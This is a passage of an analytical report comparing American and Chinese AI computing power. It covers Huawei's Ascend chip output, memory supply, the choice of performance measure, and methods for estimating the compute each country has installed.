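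Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and it warns readers to treat the result as a scenario. The supply of Chinese HBM is also uncertain. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping it without naming a source. If Huawei made none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, its total would fall by about 14% in H100e, so this uncertainty matters more for forecasts of later years than for 2026.

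The dies are easier to account for. Making 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 4,400 of SMIC's wafers a month at a 35% yield, or about 12,500 at 12.5%. That is 7% to 21% of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues projected for 2026. If SMIC made them, as Epoch AI expects for most 950 dies, China now makes AI processors in volume, which IFP doubted in 2025.

Huawei's 880,000 H100e equals about 230,000 B300e by TPP, twice the figure behind IFP's 31-to-1 estimate. Other companies add to China's total. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were likely to take a larger share of the Chinese market for AI servers. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese-made AI compute at 80%, while Bernstein's 2025 estimate implies two thirds. Those shares would put China's total for 2026 between 1.1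 million and 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e, partly because its chips are much faster. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

### Whether the gap widens after 2026

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia. He estimated each company's total computing power by multiplying the chip speeds in its published plans by assumed production. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as fast as Huawei's, and under those plans the gap would grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. In McGuire's median scenario, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, but their total computing power would fall from just under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%.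 His aggressive scenario, which includes the 2 million chips for 2026 mentioned earlier, doubled all three production numbers, and Huawei's computing power still fell from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

McGuire's aggressive scenario, which assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, has turned out closer to the later estimates for that year. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between his two scenarios. McGuire underestimated Huawei's volume, but he was not far wrong about the size of the gap, because Huawei would have to make many times more chips to offset the difference in speed.

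McGuire's forecast for 2027 is based on a Huawei plan that has since changed. He assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s that year, because its next chip, the 960, was not due until the last quarter. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei said it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that this brings the 960DT, the version for training, forward by three quarters. Huawei plans for each generation to be twice as fast as the last. If every Ascend made in 2027 were a 960, Huawei's share in McGuire's aggressive scenario would be about 4% instead of 2%, which would stop the gap from widening but not close it.

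Foreign memory matters more to the trend than the launch date. Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out smuggled and stockpiled HBM as well as the slower memory in the 950PR. It divided the gap with Nvidia into the supply of usable HBM and the compute that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200

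2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

On this measure the gap halves, because Chinese memory production grows quickly from almost nothing. But Nvidia's actual lead over Huawei in 2026 is about 25 to 1, since Huawei also has other memory to use. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone by 2028, that lead would grow to about 100 to 1. McGuire could therefore be right that the gap will widen, even if China's own industry progresses rapidly. However, the 100-to-1 figure may be too high, because if the 960PR uses slower memory, as the 950PR does, Huawei could again make many more chips than its HBM supply would allow.

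Forecasts beyond 2028 depend on how much memory production China adds. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese makers together use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100e a year, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

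### Evidence of faster progress

CXMT's memory production is the development most likely to make these forecasts wrong. In early 2026 the company was struggling with HBM3, an older generation, and had reportedly delayed it to the second half of the year, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that by August the company was making small quantities of the more advanced HBM3E. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing this memory and hoped to use it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

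Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reported in October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E output worked. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3E in 2024, and people familiar with CXMT put the company three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Investor. CXMT's decision to start production anyway suggests that Chinese chip designers badly need the memory. Manufacturers also raise their yield, the share of output that works, by running a production line, and a rise from 25% to 50% would double CXMT's supply from the same number of wafers.

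Huawei plans to catch up on density with a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits on top of each other. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, said in May 2026 that it would allow 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Epoch AI interprets this as two stacked layers of much coarser transistors that together match the density of a 1.4-nanometre chip. Huawei is trying the technique on phone processors first and does not plan to use it in an Ascend until 2030, so it will not affect AI chip production in 2027 or 2028. Yield is again the obstacle, because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in the Kirin example, half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would.

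There is less evidence of progress in training on Chinese chips. In January 2024, the Chinese company iFlytek released the first language model reportedly trained entirely on domestic hardware, according to Blablová and Rahman. When DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to Epoch AI. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained mostly on Nvidia chips and used domestic chips more for running finished models.

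### What Huawei and Chinese analysts say

Huawei's executives talk mostly about chip design and linking chips together. Eric Xu, then the company's rotating chairman, promised in September 2025 to release a new chip every year and double the compute each time, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. He also announced that Huawei had its own HBM. A year later Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new staff that the company was closing the gap through chip architecture and wanted its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model. Huawei's David Wang said the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips, to more than 370 customers. He didn't say how many chips they contain, so the figure can't be used to check production estimates.

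Huawei is more open about being short of supply. At its September conference, it acknowledged that it couldn't keep up with demand. It had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that a shortage of components was the reason. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, half the number that Epoch AI estimated Huawei would make in 2026. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling abroad. This evidence is consistent with the view that Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of parts rather than a lack of customers.

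Chinese analysts put more weight on factories and running costs. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang, who said that China was making more mainstream chips as new factories opened, but that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck. He expected the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time, but thought China could match or beat the US at making AI cheap enough for wide use.

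Tao also cites SMIC's total capacity, which rose from 1.02 million wafers a month to 1.12 million in the year to September 2026. That count is in 8-inch wafers and covers every kind of chip SMIC makes. The 1.12 million is equivalent to about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for AI chips, and Patel and colleagues estimate that only about 60,000 of those would be advanced enough for an Ascend. SMIC's overall growth of 10% therefore gives little indication of how many AI chips China can make.

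## How the performance measure changes the ratio

Totals in H100e or B300e add up the peak arithmetic speeds of very different chips, which may not be the speed that matters for a given job. One B300 equals 5.0 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs by total processing performance (TPP), 3.3 by 8-bit speed, and 2.5 by memory bandwidth.

The table shows how many H100e one chip equals by each measure. Most of the specifications used come from IFP and from Blablová and Rahman.

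| Chip | By TPP | By 8-bit speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

The ratio depends on the performance measure because the two countries have different mixes of chips. The US has most of the B300s, and China has the Ascends and H20s.

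### The H20 and memory bandwidth

ChinaTalk counts China's roughly 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100e. But an H20 moves about 4.0 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 3.3 for an H100. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips equal 1.8 million H100e, eight times ChinaTalk's count.

Bandwidth limits how fast a model writes its answer because the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for every token (a word or part of a word) and does little arithmetic with each one. An H20 has more bandwidth than an H100, so it can write answers faster, but it is only about a seventh as fast in training or in processing a long query. Serving many users at once also shifts the comparison toward the H100, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody, which makes arithmetic speed matter more. An H20 is therefore equivalent to between 0.15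 and 1.2 H100s, depending on the task.

By contrast, the H100e measure understates the H200, which counts as one H100e even though its memory is larger and faster than the H100's. According to IFP, Nvidia reports that the H200 can run language models up to twice as fast.

Switching from arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth reduces the American lead, because a B300 equals about the same number of H100s on either measure, while H20s and Ascends count for more by bandwidth. Pilz and Khan's December 2026 report puts the lead of the top five US companies at 10 to 1 by processing speed and 6.2 to 1 by memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's chip counts suggest a similar shift. Revaluing only the H20s and Ascends in those counts by bandwidth raises China's total from 2.8 million H100e to about 4.6 million, which would reduce a 10-to-1 lead to 6.1 to 1 if the American total stayed the same. The close agreement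 is partly luck, because the two calculations cover different sets of chips.

The 10-to-1 ratio is the better guide to the US lead in training. Running models takes both arithmetic and bandwidth, so the lead there is probably between the two ratios.

The difference could also matter for policy. In a December 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of American capacity, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. A US lead of 10 to 1 would put China at that cap, while a lead of 6.2 to 1 would put it at 16% of American capacity. The letter did take memory and network bandwidth into account. Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, dropped the cap and would instead limit exports to chips at most 10% better than the best that China can make at scale.

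### Why the same chips give 21 to 1 or 49 to 1

A chip can only calculate quickly in a number format that its circuits support. The B300 does about 5,000 trillion operations a second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4. The H100, H200 and Ascend 910C have no 4-bit mode. A B300 is therefore worth 2.5 H100s to a developer who calculates in FP8, and 7.6 to one who can do everything in FP4.

IFP's October 2025 estimate of 31 to 1 used TPP, which gives the B300 partial credit for its FP4 mode. When a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest product of speed and bit length sets its TPP:

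FP8: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000

FP4: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The B300's TPP is therefore 60,000, which is 50% higher than its 8-bit speed alone would give. The H100 and the 910C get no such increase. IFP warned in December that TPP comparisons across chip generations can be misleading, because TPP treats operations in different formats as interchangeable.

In the December report, IFP replaced TPP with two cases, one in which AI companies use only FP8 and one in which they also exploit FP4. The October inputs are enough to reproduce both results. By TPP, IFP had expected US buyers to get 5.17 million B300e in 2026, and Chinese factories to make 167,000. In FP8, the B300 loses its bonus, so the same Chinese chips are worth 250,000 B300e:

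5.17 million ÷ 250,000 ≈ 21

For the FP4 case, IFP tripled the value of the American chips that can use the format. It included all of Nvidia's output, which is 63% of the US total, and half of Google's 13%, because Google's 4-bit mode is useful for inference but not for training. Tripling 69.5% of the total multiplies the whole by 2.39:

20.6 × 2.39 ≈ 49

Nothing about the chips has changed between the two results, only what their owners can do with them.

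When IFP published these figures, the evidence favoured the lower figure. No developer was known to have trained a flagship model in FP4, and most still trained in 16-bit formats, where the B300's advantage over the H100 is the same as in FP8. Nvidia's researchers had trained a model in FP4 without much loss of quality, but it had only 12 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. OpenAI's GPT-OSS stored numbers in 4 bits but mixed them with longer ones in its calculations, so it could not use the faster 4-bit circuits. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that don't support 4-bit training.

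FP4 also gives the B300 a smaller advantage in inference than in raw speed. Storing a model in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data that a chip has to read for each token, but an H200 can do this too, converting the numbers to 8 bits for the arithmetic. It then gets the same saving in the stage where memory is the bottleneck. The B300's extra speed matters mainly in processing queries.

By April 2026, ChinaTalk was writing that developers were training newer models in FP4, which would raise the ratio above 21. But the upper figure of 49 assumes that Chinese-made chips have no 4-bit mode. Huawei's specifications for the Ascend 950 include one that is twice as fast as its 8-bit mode, and the 950 accounts for about 60% of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If Chinese developers used the 4-bit mode fully, the upper figure would fall to about 35.

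### Two meanings of B300e

Pilz and Khan also count in B300e, but they compare chips by dense 8-bit speed instead of TPP, so their B300e equals about 2.5 H100e, compared with 3.8 in IFP's October report. Using the slightly lower B300 speed of 4,500 trillion operations a second, as IFP does in its own analysis of servers, reduces the 2.5 to 2.3.

A B300 counts as one B300e in both reports, so the choice of definition affects the counts for older and Chinese chips. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 230,000 B300e when measured by TPP, but 350,000 to 390,000 when measured by 8-bit speed. Comparing an American total from one report with a Chinese total from the other could easily give a ratio that is wrong by half.

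Nvidia advertises both "dense" and "sparse" speeds. Sparse speeds are twice as high because the chip skips numbers that have been set to zero. ChinaTalk lists the B200, a close relative of the B300, at 10,000 trillion dense operations a second at 8 bits. IFP lists it at 5,000 trillion, so ChinaTalk probably used the sparse figure by mistake.

### Peak speed and working speed

Even a correct specification may not predict how fast a chip works. Nvidia markets its GB200 system as 30 times faster at inference than the H200, although the arithmetic gap at 8 bits is 2.5-fold and the bandwidth gap 1.7-fold. IFP traced the claim to test conditions that favoured the newer chips. Nvidia ran them in FP4 and the older ones in FP8, which accounts for a factor of 2. It also linked 72 of the newer chips closely together but only eight of the older ones, which accounts for a further factor of 3.5. Without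 those two advantages, the claimed speedup falls to 4.3-fold.

Nvidia's test of single B200s in FP8, without the large network, also found a 4.3-fold gain. Even a fair comparison can therefore favour the newer chip by more than its arithmetic or bandwidth would suggest. IFP then divided this gain by 2.5 to account for the H200's lower price, which left a 1.7-fold advantage per dollar. The per-dollar figure is useful for a buyer who can get as many chips as it can pay for, but the 4.3-fold figure matters more for a country whose chip supply is limited.

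In the best-known test of a Huawei chip, DeepSeek put the Ascend 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% based on published specifications. Blablová and Rahman interpret this as 60% of the H100's theoretical peak. Since real H100s reach only 70% to 75% of that peak, a 910C would then do about 80% to 85% of an H100's actual work. If DeepSeek instead compared measured speeds, a 910C does about 60% of an H100's actual work, roughly a fifth less than the usual conversion assumes. Using that lower figure would reduce ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power by only 4%.

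### Can China make up for weaker chips with more of them?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that the weakness of Chinese chips hardly matters. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI is a parallel computing problem and that China's energy is free, so "why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together"? According to *The Idea That China Can’t Have AI Chips Is Nonsense* (2026), a summary of part of the interview, he also said that China had fully powered data centres standing empty and that optical links between chips could make up for limited memory bandwidth. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* objects that Huang made conflicting claims by saying both that his chips were far better and that China already had all the chipmaking capability it needed.

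Huawei has built a system on the principle that Huang described. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, describes how the system joins 384 Ascend chips in one network, where each chip can exchange data directly with any other. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 chips. The table compares the two, using figures from Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* and TechSpot's *Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outpace Nvidia in the AI race, study suggests*.

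| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 300,000 | 180,000 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | | | 2.1 |
| Memory capacity | | | 3.6 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

By using more than five times as many chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix outperforms Nvidia's system on every listed measure except power. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) judged it more advanced than Nvidia's by some measures, with the innovation more in the system than in the chip. How much more energy CloudMatrix uses also depends on the measure. According to the technical site BestHub, it uses 2.3 times as much energy as Nvidia's system per unit of arithmetic, 1.8 times as much per unit of bandwidth and only 1.1 times as much per unit of memory.

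Huang is right that China can afford the electricity. An analyst quoted in GIXtools' *Huawei showcases CloudMatrix 384 AI system to rival Nvidia's flagship* says it costs up to four times less there than in the US. At a quarter of the price, a system that uses 2.3 times the energy still has a lower electricity bill. However, IFP assumes that energy makes up only 10% of the cost of a B300 cluster, so even free electricity would save little. The chips cost much more, and IFP estimated that Nvidia's planned B30A would offer 2.9 times the TPP of Huawei's 910C per dollar of purchase price, or about 1.9 times at 8-bit speed.

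China's main difficulty is getting the additional chips. Matching Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would take about 30 million 910Cs, some 20 times as many chips as Huawei was expected to make that year. At CloudMatrix's power consumption per chip, they would need 44 gigawatts. Huang's argument therefore holds for a single large cluster but not for the national total. CSIS was considering single clusters when it judged that China could match the biggest American training clusters.

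### Networking and software

ChinaTalk replied to Huang that linking many weak chips fails even when their combined arithmetic speed matches that of fewer strong ones. It imagined two countries, each with computing power equal to 2 million H100s. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, many of them the latest, and "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, mostly H20s and other weak chips. ChinaTalk concluded that only Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of frontier models, because Huaweiopolis would fall behind in precision, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

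The US lead over China is smaller in memory bandwidth than in 8-bit arithmetic when Nvidia's B200 is compared with the 910C and H20. A 910C has less bandwidth than a B200, but about a third more for each unit of 8-bit arithmetic, and an H20 has far more per unit than either. A country with enough 910Cs or H20s to match the arithmetic of a stock of B200s would therefore have more memory bandwidth, as CloudMatrix does.

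The networking argument is much stronger. Chips exchange data with each other far more slowly than with their own memory. In a group of eight B200s, the combined memory bandwidth is 64 terabytes a second, while the network bandwidth is 14.4 terabytes a second. Spreading a job over more chips sends more of its data over the slower network. In training, the chips also have to combine their results after each step, so they all wait for the slowest. Huawei's network carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's equivalent, according to Blablová and Rahman, and each chip in CloudMatrix needs 14 optical transceivers, devices that turn electrical signals into light and back.

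For inference, these obstacles look manageable. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on CloudMatrix. Part of R1 is divided into many "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token. The team placed the experts on separate processor dies, which puts a heavy load on the network connecting them. Each chip still generated 1,943 tokens a second, at under 50 milliseconds per token for each user. That was more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed than in published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800.

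The comparison favours Huawei somewhat, because the 910C has more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic and generating tokens depends on bandwidth. Serving each user faster also reduced output sharply, to 538 tokens a second per chip when the team required each token in under 15 milliseconds. But the test shows that software written for the hardware can use several hundred Ascends together efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese companies were running strong open models on Huawei and Cambricon chips by October 2025.

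Huang's case is weakest for large training runs. Huawei introduced CANN, the software developers use to program its chips, twelve years after Nvidia introduced its equivalent, CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable and badly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to keep their systems running. During inference, other machines can take over queries from one that crashes, but a crash can stop a training run that depends on every chip. As of July 2025, Huawei's own publicly disclosed training runs had used several thousand Ascend chips, while frontier developers were training on hundreds of thousands of chips. The software was still a handicap in November 2026, when *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed China's "maturing chip stacks" among the pressures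 on its AI developers.

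## Estimating the compute already installed

Analysts estimate how much compute a country already has by listing the data centres they can find, adding up the chips that companies have bought or made, or working backwards from how much AI people use. Estimates for 2025 imply that the US has about 5 to 14 times as much compute as China. They differ mostly because only some include smuggled and rented chips in China's total.

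### Known data centres

The fivefold lead that IFP used comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The paper compares countries using 470 systems found through company announcements, web searches and existing lists of supercomputers. It includes a system if its chips stood on one campus and if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time.

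In March 2025 the American systems had a combined 16-bit speed of 910 exaFLOP/s and the Chinese systems 190, a ratio of 4.8 to 1. (One exaFLOP/s, which Chinese officials write as EFLOPS, is a million trillion operations a second.) The paper also gives the totals in H100e, as 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. This ratio is higher because the H100e conversion uses a chip's 8-bit speed where it has one, and most American chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Using 8-bit speeds barely raises the Chinese total. That may be partly because some Chinese chips have no 8-bit mode, but Chinese owners also often publish a speed without stating its precision, so the true 8-bit ratio could be lower than 7.7.

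The researchers think they found 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. In a sample that small, one machine can change the result. Colossus, which the American company xAI built in Tennessee, had 200 exaFLOP/s, slightly more than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined. Without it, the US lead in 16-bit computing power would fall from 4.8 times China's total to 3.7 times.

Coverage is also uneven. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's chips but none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the chips that Google designs for its own use. It has under 1.5% of the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold to China, and no H20s. Actual coverage of China is higher, because the dataset records some Chinese systems by their total speed without identifying the chips. The missing Chinese chips still make the US lead look too large, and the missing Google chips have the opposite effect.

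Chinese owners have reasons to hide their systems. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, US sanctions often followed the announcement of a Chinese supercomputer, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the best-known ranking. Anyone running smuggled chips has even more reason to keep quiet. To see whether this secrecy had distorted their data, the researchers compared it with estimates of China's total 16-bit computing speed from IDC, a market research firm. Their data covered between 10% and 20% of IDC's total in every year from 2020 to 2024, with the highest share in 2024.

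Secrecy therefore doesn't seem to have made coverage of China worse than coverage of other countries. The real 16-bit lead would be nearly 10 to 1 if the researchers found 20% of China's compute but only 10% of America's, and 2.4 to 1 if those percentages were swapped. IDC's total also includes computers too small for the dataset, so coverage of large Chinese systems is probably higher than the comparison shows. The fivefold estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

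The survey's shares remain in use despite their age. In June 2026, *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), still used the 75% share from 2025 to describe American dominance. The paper gave the figure's date, but world AI compute had more than tripled since then.

A RAND commentary published a few weeks after the survey gives similar shares, 77% for the US and 12% for China. It also gives the US a tenfold lead, which would put China's share at only 7.7%. The commentary doesn't show how it arrived at the shares or the lead, so it adds little to the survey as evidence.

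### Chips by owner

Counting chip sales avoids having to find the buildings that house the chips. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each designer has sold, mostly from company revenue, and divides them among buyers. For Nvidia's chips, it starts with analysts' estimates of how much each large customer spent and checks them against the customers' capital spending. Epoch AI assigns to China nearly all the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the export rules, along with Huawei's.

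Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the share held by the five largest American owners rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, while China's share fell. These five therefore owned about 14 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies.

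That ratio is too high because China's 5% leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and because Epoch AI tracks only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which excludes every other Chinese designer. In late April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e and described it as roughly a third of China's total compute, which would put the total at about 2 million H100e. The five American companies' 71% is about 14.2 million, so the lead would be roughly 7 to 1. It would be about 9 to 1 at the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling (290,000 H100e) and about 5 to 1 at the high end (1.6 million).

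Epoch AI counts most chips when the chipmaker books the revenue, which can happen when the chips reach a server assembler rather than the final customer. World AI compute doubles about every seven months, so if chips took three months to start running after being counted, about a quarter of those sold so far wouldn't be running yet. American companies have increased their purchases faster than Chinese companies, so the delay affects them more. The US lead in running chips is therefore probably a little smaller than its lead in chips owned.

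### ChinaTalk's tally of China's chips

In April 2026, ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, about a seventh of the 20 million worldwide.

Legal imports, at 460,000 H100e, are the best-documented part of the estimate. H20s account for almost half of that total, H800s for a quarter, and A800s and A100s bought before October 2022 for most of the rest. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100s, because Nvidia sold them worldwide.

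Chinese-designed chips total 904,000 H100e, of which Huawei accounts for about 700,000. Alibaba's T-Head comes next with 70,500, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. ChinaTalk had no sales records for smuggled and rented chips, so it used simulations.

The table adds these sources one at a time and recalculates the US lead after each. The lower figure counts only the five large American owners' 14.2 million H100e. The higher figure counts every chip outside the Chinese total as American, which overstates the lead because other countries have some of those chips.

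| Chips added | H100e | 90% range | China's total so far | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 0.90 million | 16–21 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.37 million | 10–14 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 1.82 million | 7.8–10 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 2.84 million | 5–6 |

So the US has 8 to 10 times as much computing power as China if only the chips inside China count as Chinese, and 5 to 6 times as much if rented chips are included. Some of the rented chips probably belong to the five American companies, so they are counted on both sides. If all of them belonged to those companies, subtracting them from the US total would lower the lead to 4.6 times.

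ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e for the total. Adding up the low ends of the four estimates, and then the high ends, gives almost exactly those figures. That range would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the range would be closer to 2.2 million to 4 million. Even under ChinaTalk's wider range, the US leads by at least 3 to 1.

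ChinaTalk took most of its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, so its tally is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's ownership data. Those two groups total 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world total, which is close to Epoch AI's "just over 5%", as expected from the shared data. ChinaTalk's own estimates mainly cover chips from smaller Chinese designers, smuggled chips and rented chips.

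The individual counts also show that most of China's chips are weak. The legal imports and Chinese-designed chips number about 4.4 million, close to CSIS's projection of 4.6 million, and their average speed is less than a third of an H100's.

ChinaTalk didn't subtract chips that have worn out, which makes its estimate too high, and some of the A100s are now more than five years old. Its figures for several small Chinese designers stop in June 2025, which makes the estimate too low. Both errors are small next to the uncertainty about smuggling and renting.

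The estimated lead also depends on the world total. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's figure as more than 15 million H100e, which would reduce the lead to about 4 to 1 when rented chips are included. This total and the 20 million figure probably cover different periods. Chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, roughly the difference between the two, so 20 million is the better figure for the end of the year.

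### Working backwards from use

The day after its chip tally, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the amount of computing Chinese AI services do rather than on chip sales. It then worked out how many chips China would need for that computing. The two writers compared results only after finishing, and both had reached about 2.8 million H100e.

The second estimate begins with inference. ChinaTalk calculated that serving every Chinese chatbot, business customer, recommendation algorithm and surveillance system takes 237,000 H100e running constantly. Casual users account for little of this, since about 300 million people asking a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

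Business use is the largest category, at 50,000 H100e, and estimating it took considerable judgement. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that requires at least 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk added its own estimates for OpenAI's American competitors and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. It considers anything from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e plausible. It is least confident about a miscellaneous category, mostly surveillance and military uses, to which it assigned 45,000 H100e.

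Training needs a different calculation because it happens in bursts. ChinaTalk started from DeepSeek's disclosure that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, and raised that by half because it thinks Chinese developers understate how much computing they use. It then estimated how many training runs and experiments other Chinese developers carry out, and arrived at a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, each chip provides 2,336 hours a year, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

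The remaining steps convert the compute in use into the chips that China has:

237,000 ÷ 55% = 431,000 H100e for inference, because inference chips are busy about 55% of the time

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e, including training

558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e in all

The 20% in the last step is ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of China's chips in use at any moment. The rest are in transit, in half-finished data centres, in reserve or idle. ChinaTalk based the figure on conversations and on ranges other people suggested, and it considers 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the answer is 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. ChinaTalk also gives a range of 40% to 70% for the 55% in the first step. Varying both gives a range of 1.6 million to 7.2 million H100e.

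Changing one assumption can change this estimate by a factor of three, so its agreement with the chip tally is only weak evidence that either is right. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

ChinaTalk's calculation also counts some idle time twice. It defines the 20% as the share of Chinese chips in use at a given moment, but applies that share to 558,000 H100e, which already includes chips sitting idle overnight or between training runs. The compute actually running is 237,000 H100e for inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. If that is 20% of the total, China has only about 1.4 million H100e.

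Rented chips make the match look even more like a coincidence. The tally of 2.8 million H100e includes a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The main reason for assuming that so few chips are in use is that Chinese organisations have bought many that they haven't installed or don't need, but a company paying rent for chips has less reason to leave them idle. Without rented chips, the tally is 1.8 million, which the workload method also gives if 31% of chips are in use.

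The best evidence on idle chips suggests a usage rate above 20%. An early 2025 ChinaTalk article, summarising reporting by the Chinese publications Caijing and TMTPost, reported that Chinese AI data centres offered 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and customers used 560 million of them, about a third. Local governments and inexperienced companies had rushed to buy chips, and some "10,000-chip clusters" were split across several sites, with a few hundred or a few thousand chips at each. A usage rate of one third instead of 20% would lower the workload estimate to 1.7 million H100e. The rate has probably risen since, because industry experts expected the surplus to end by mid-2025, and Chinese companies were short of chips in 2026.

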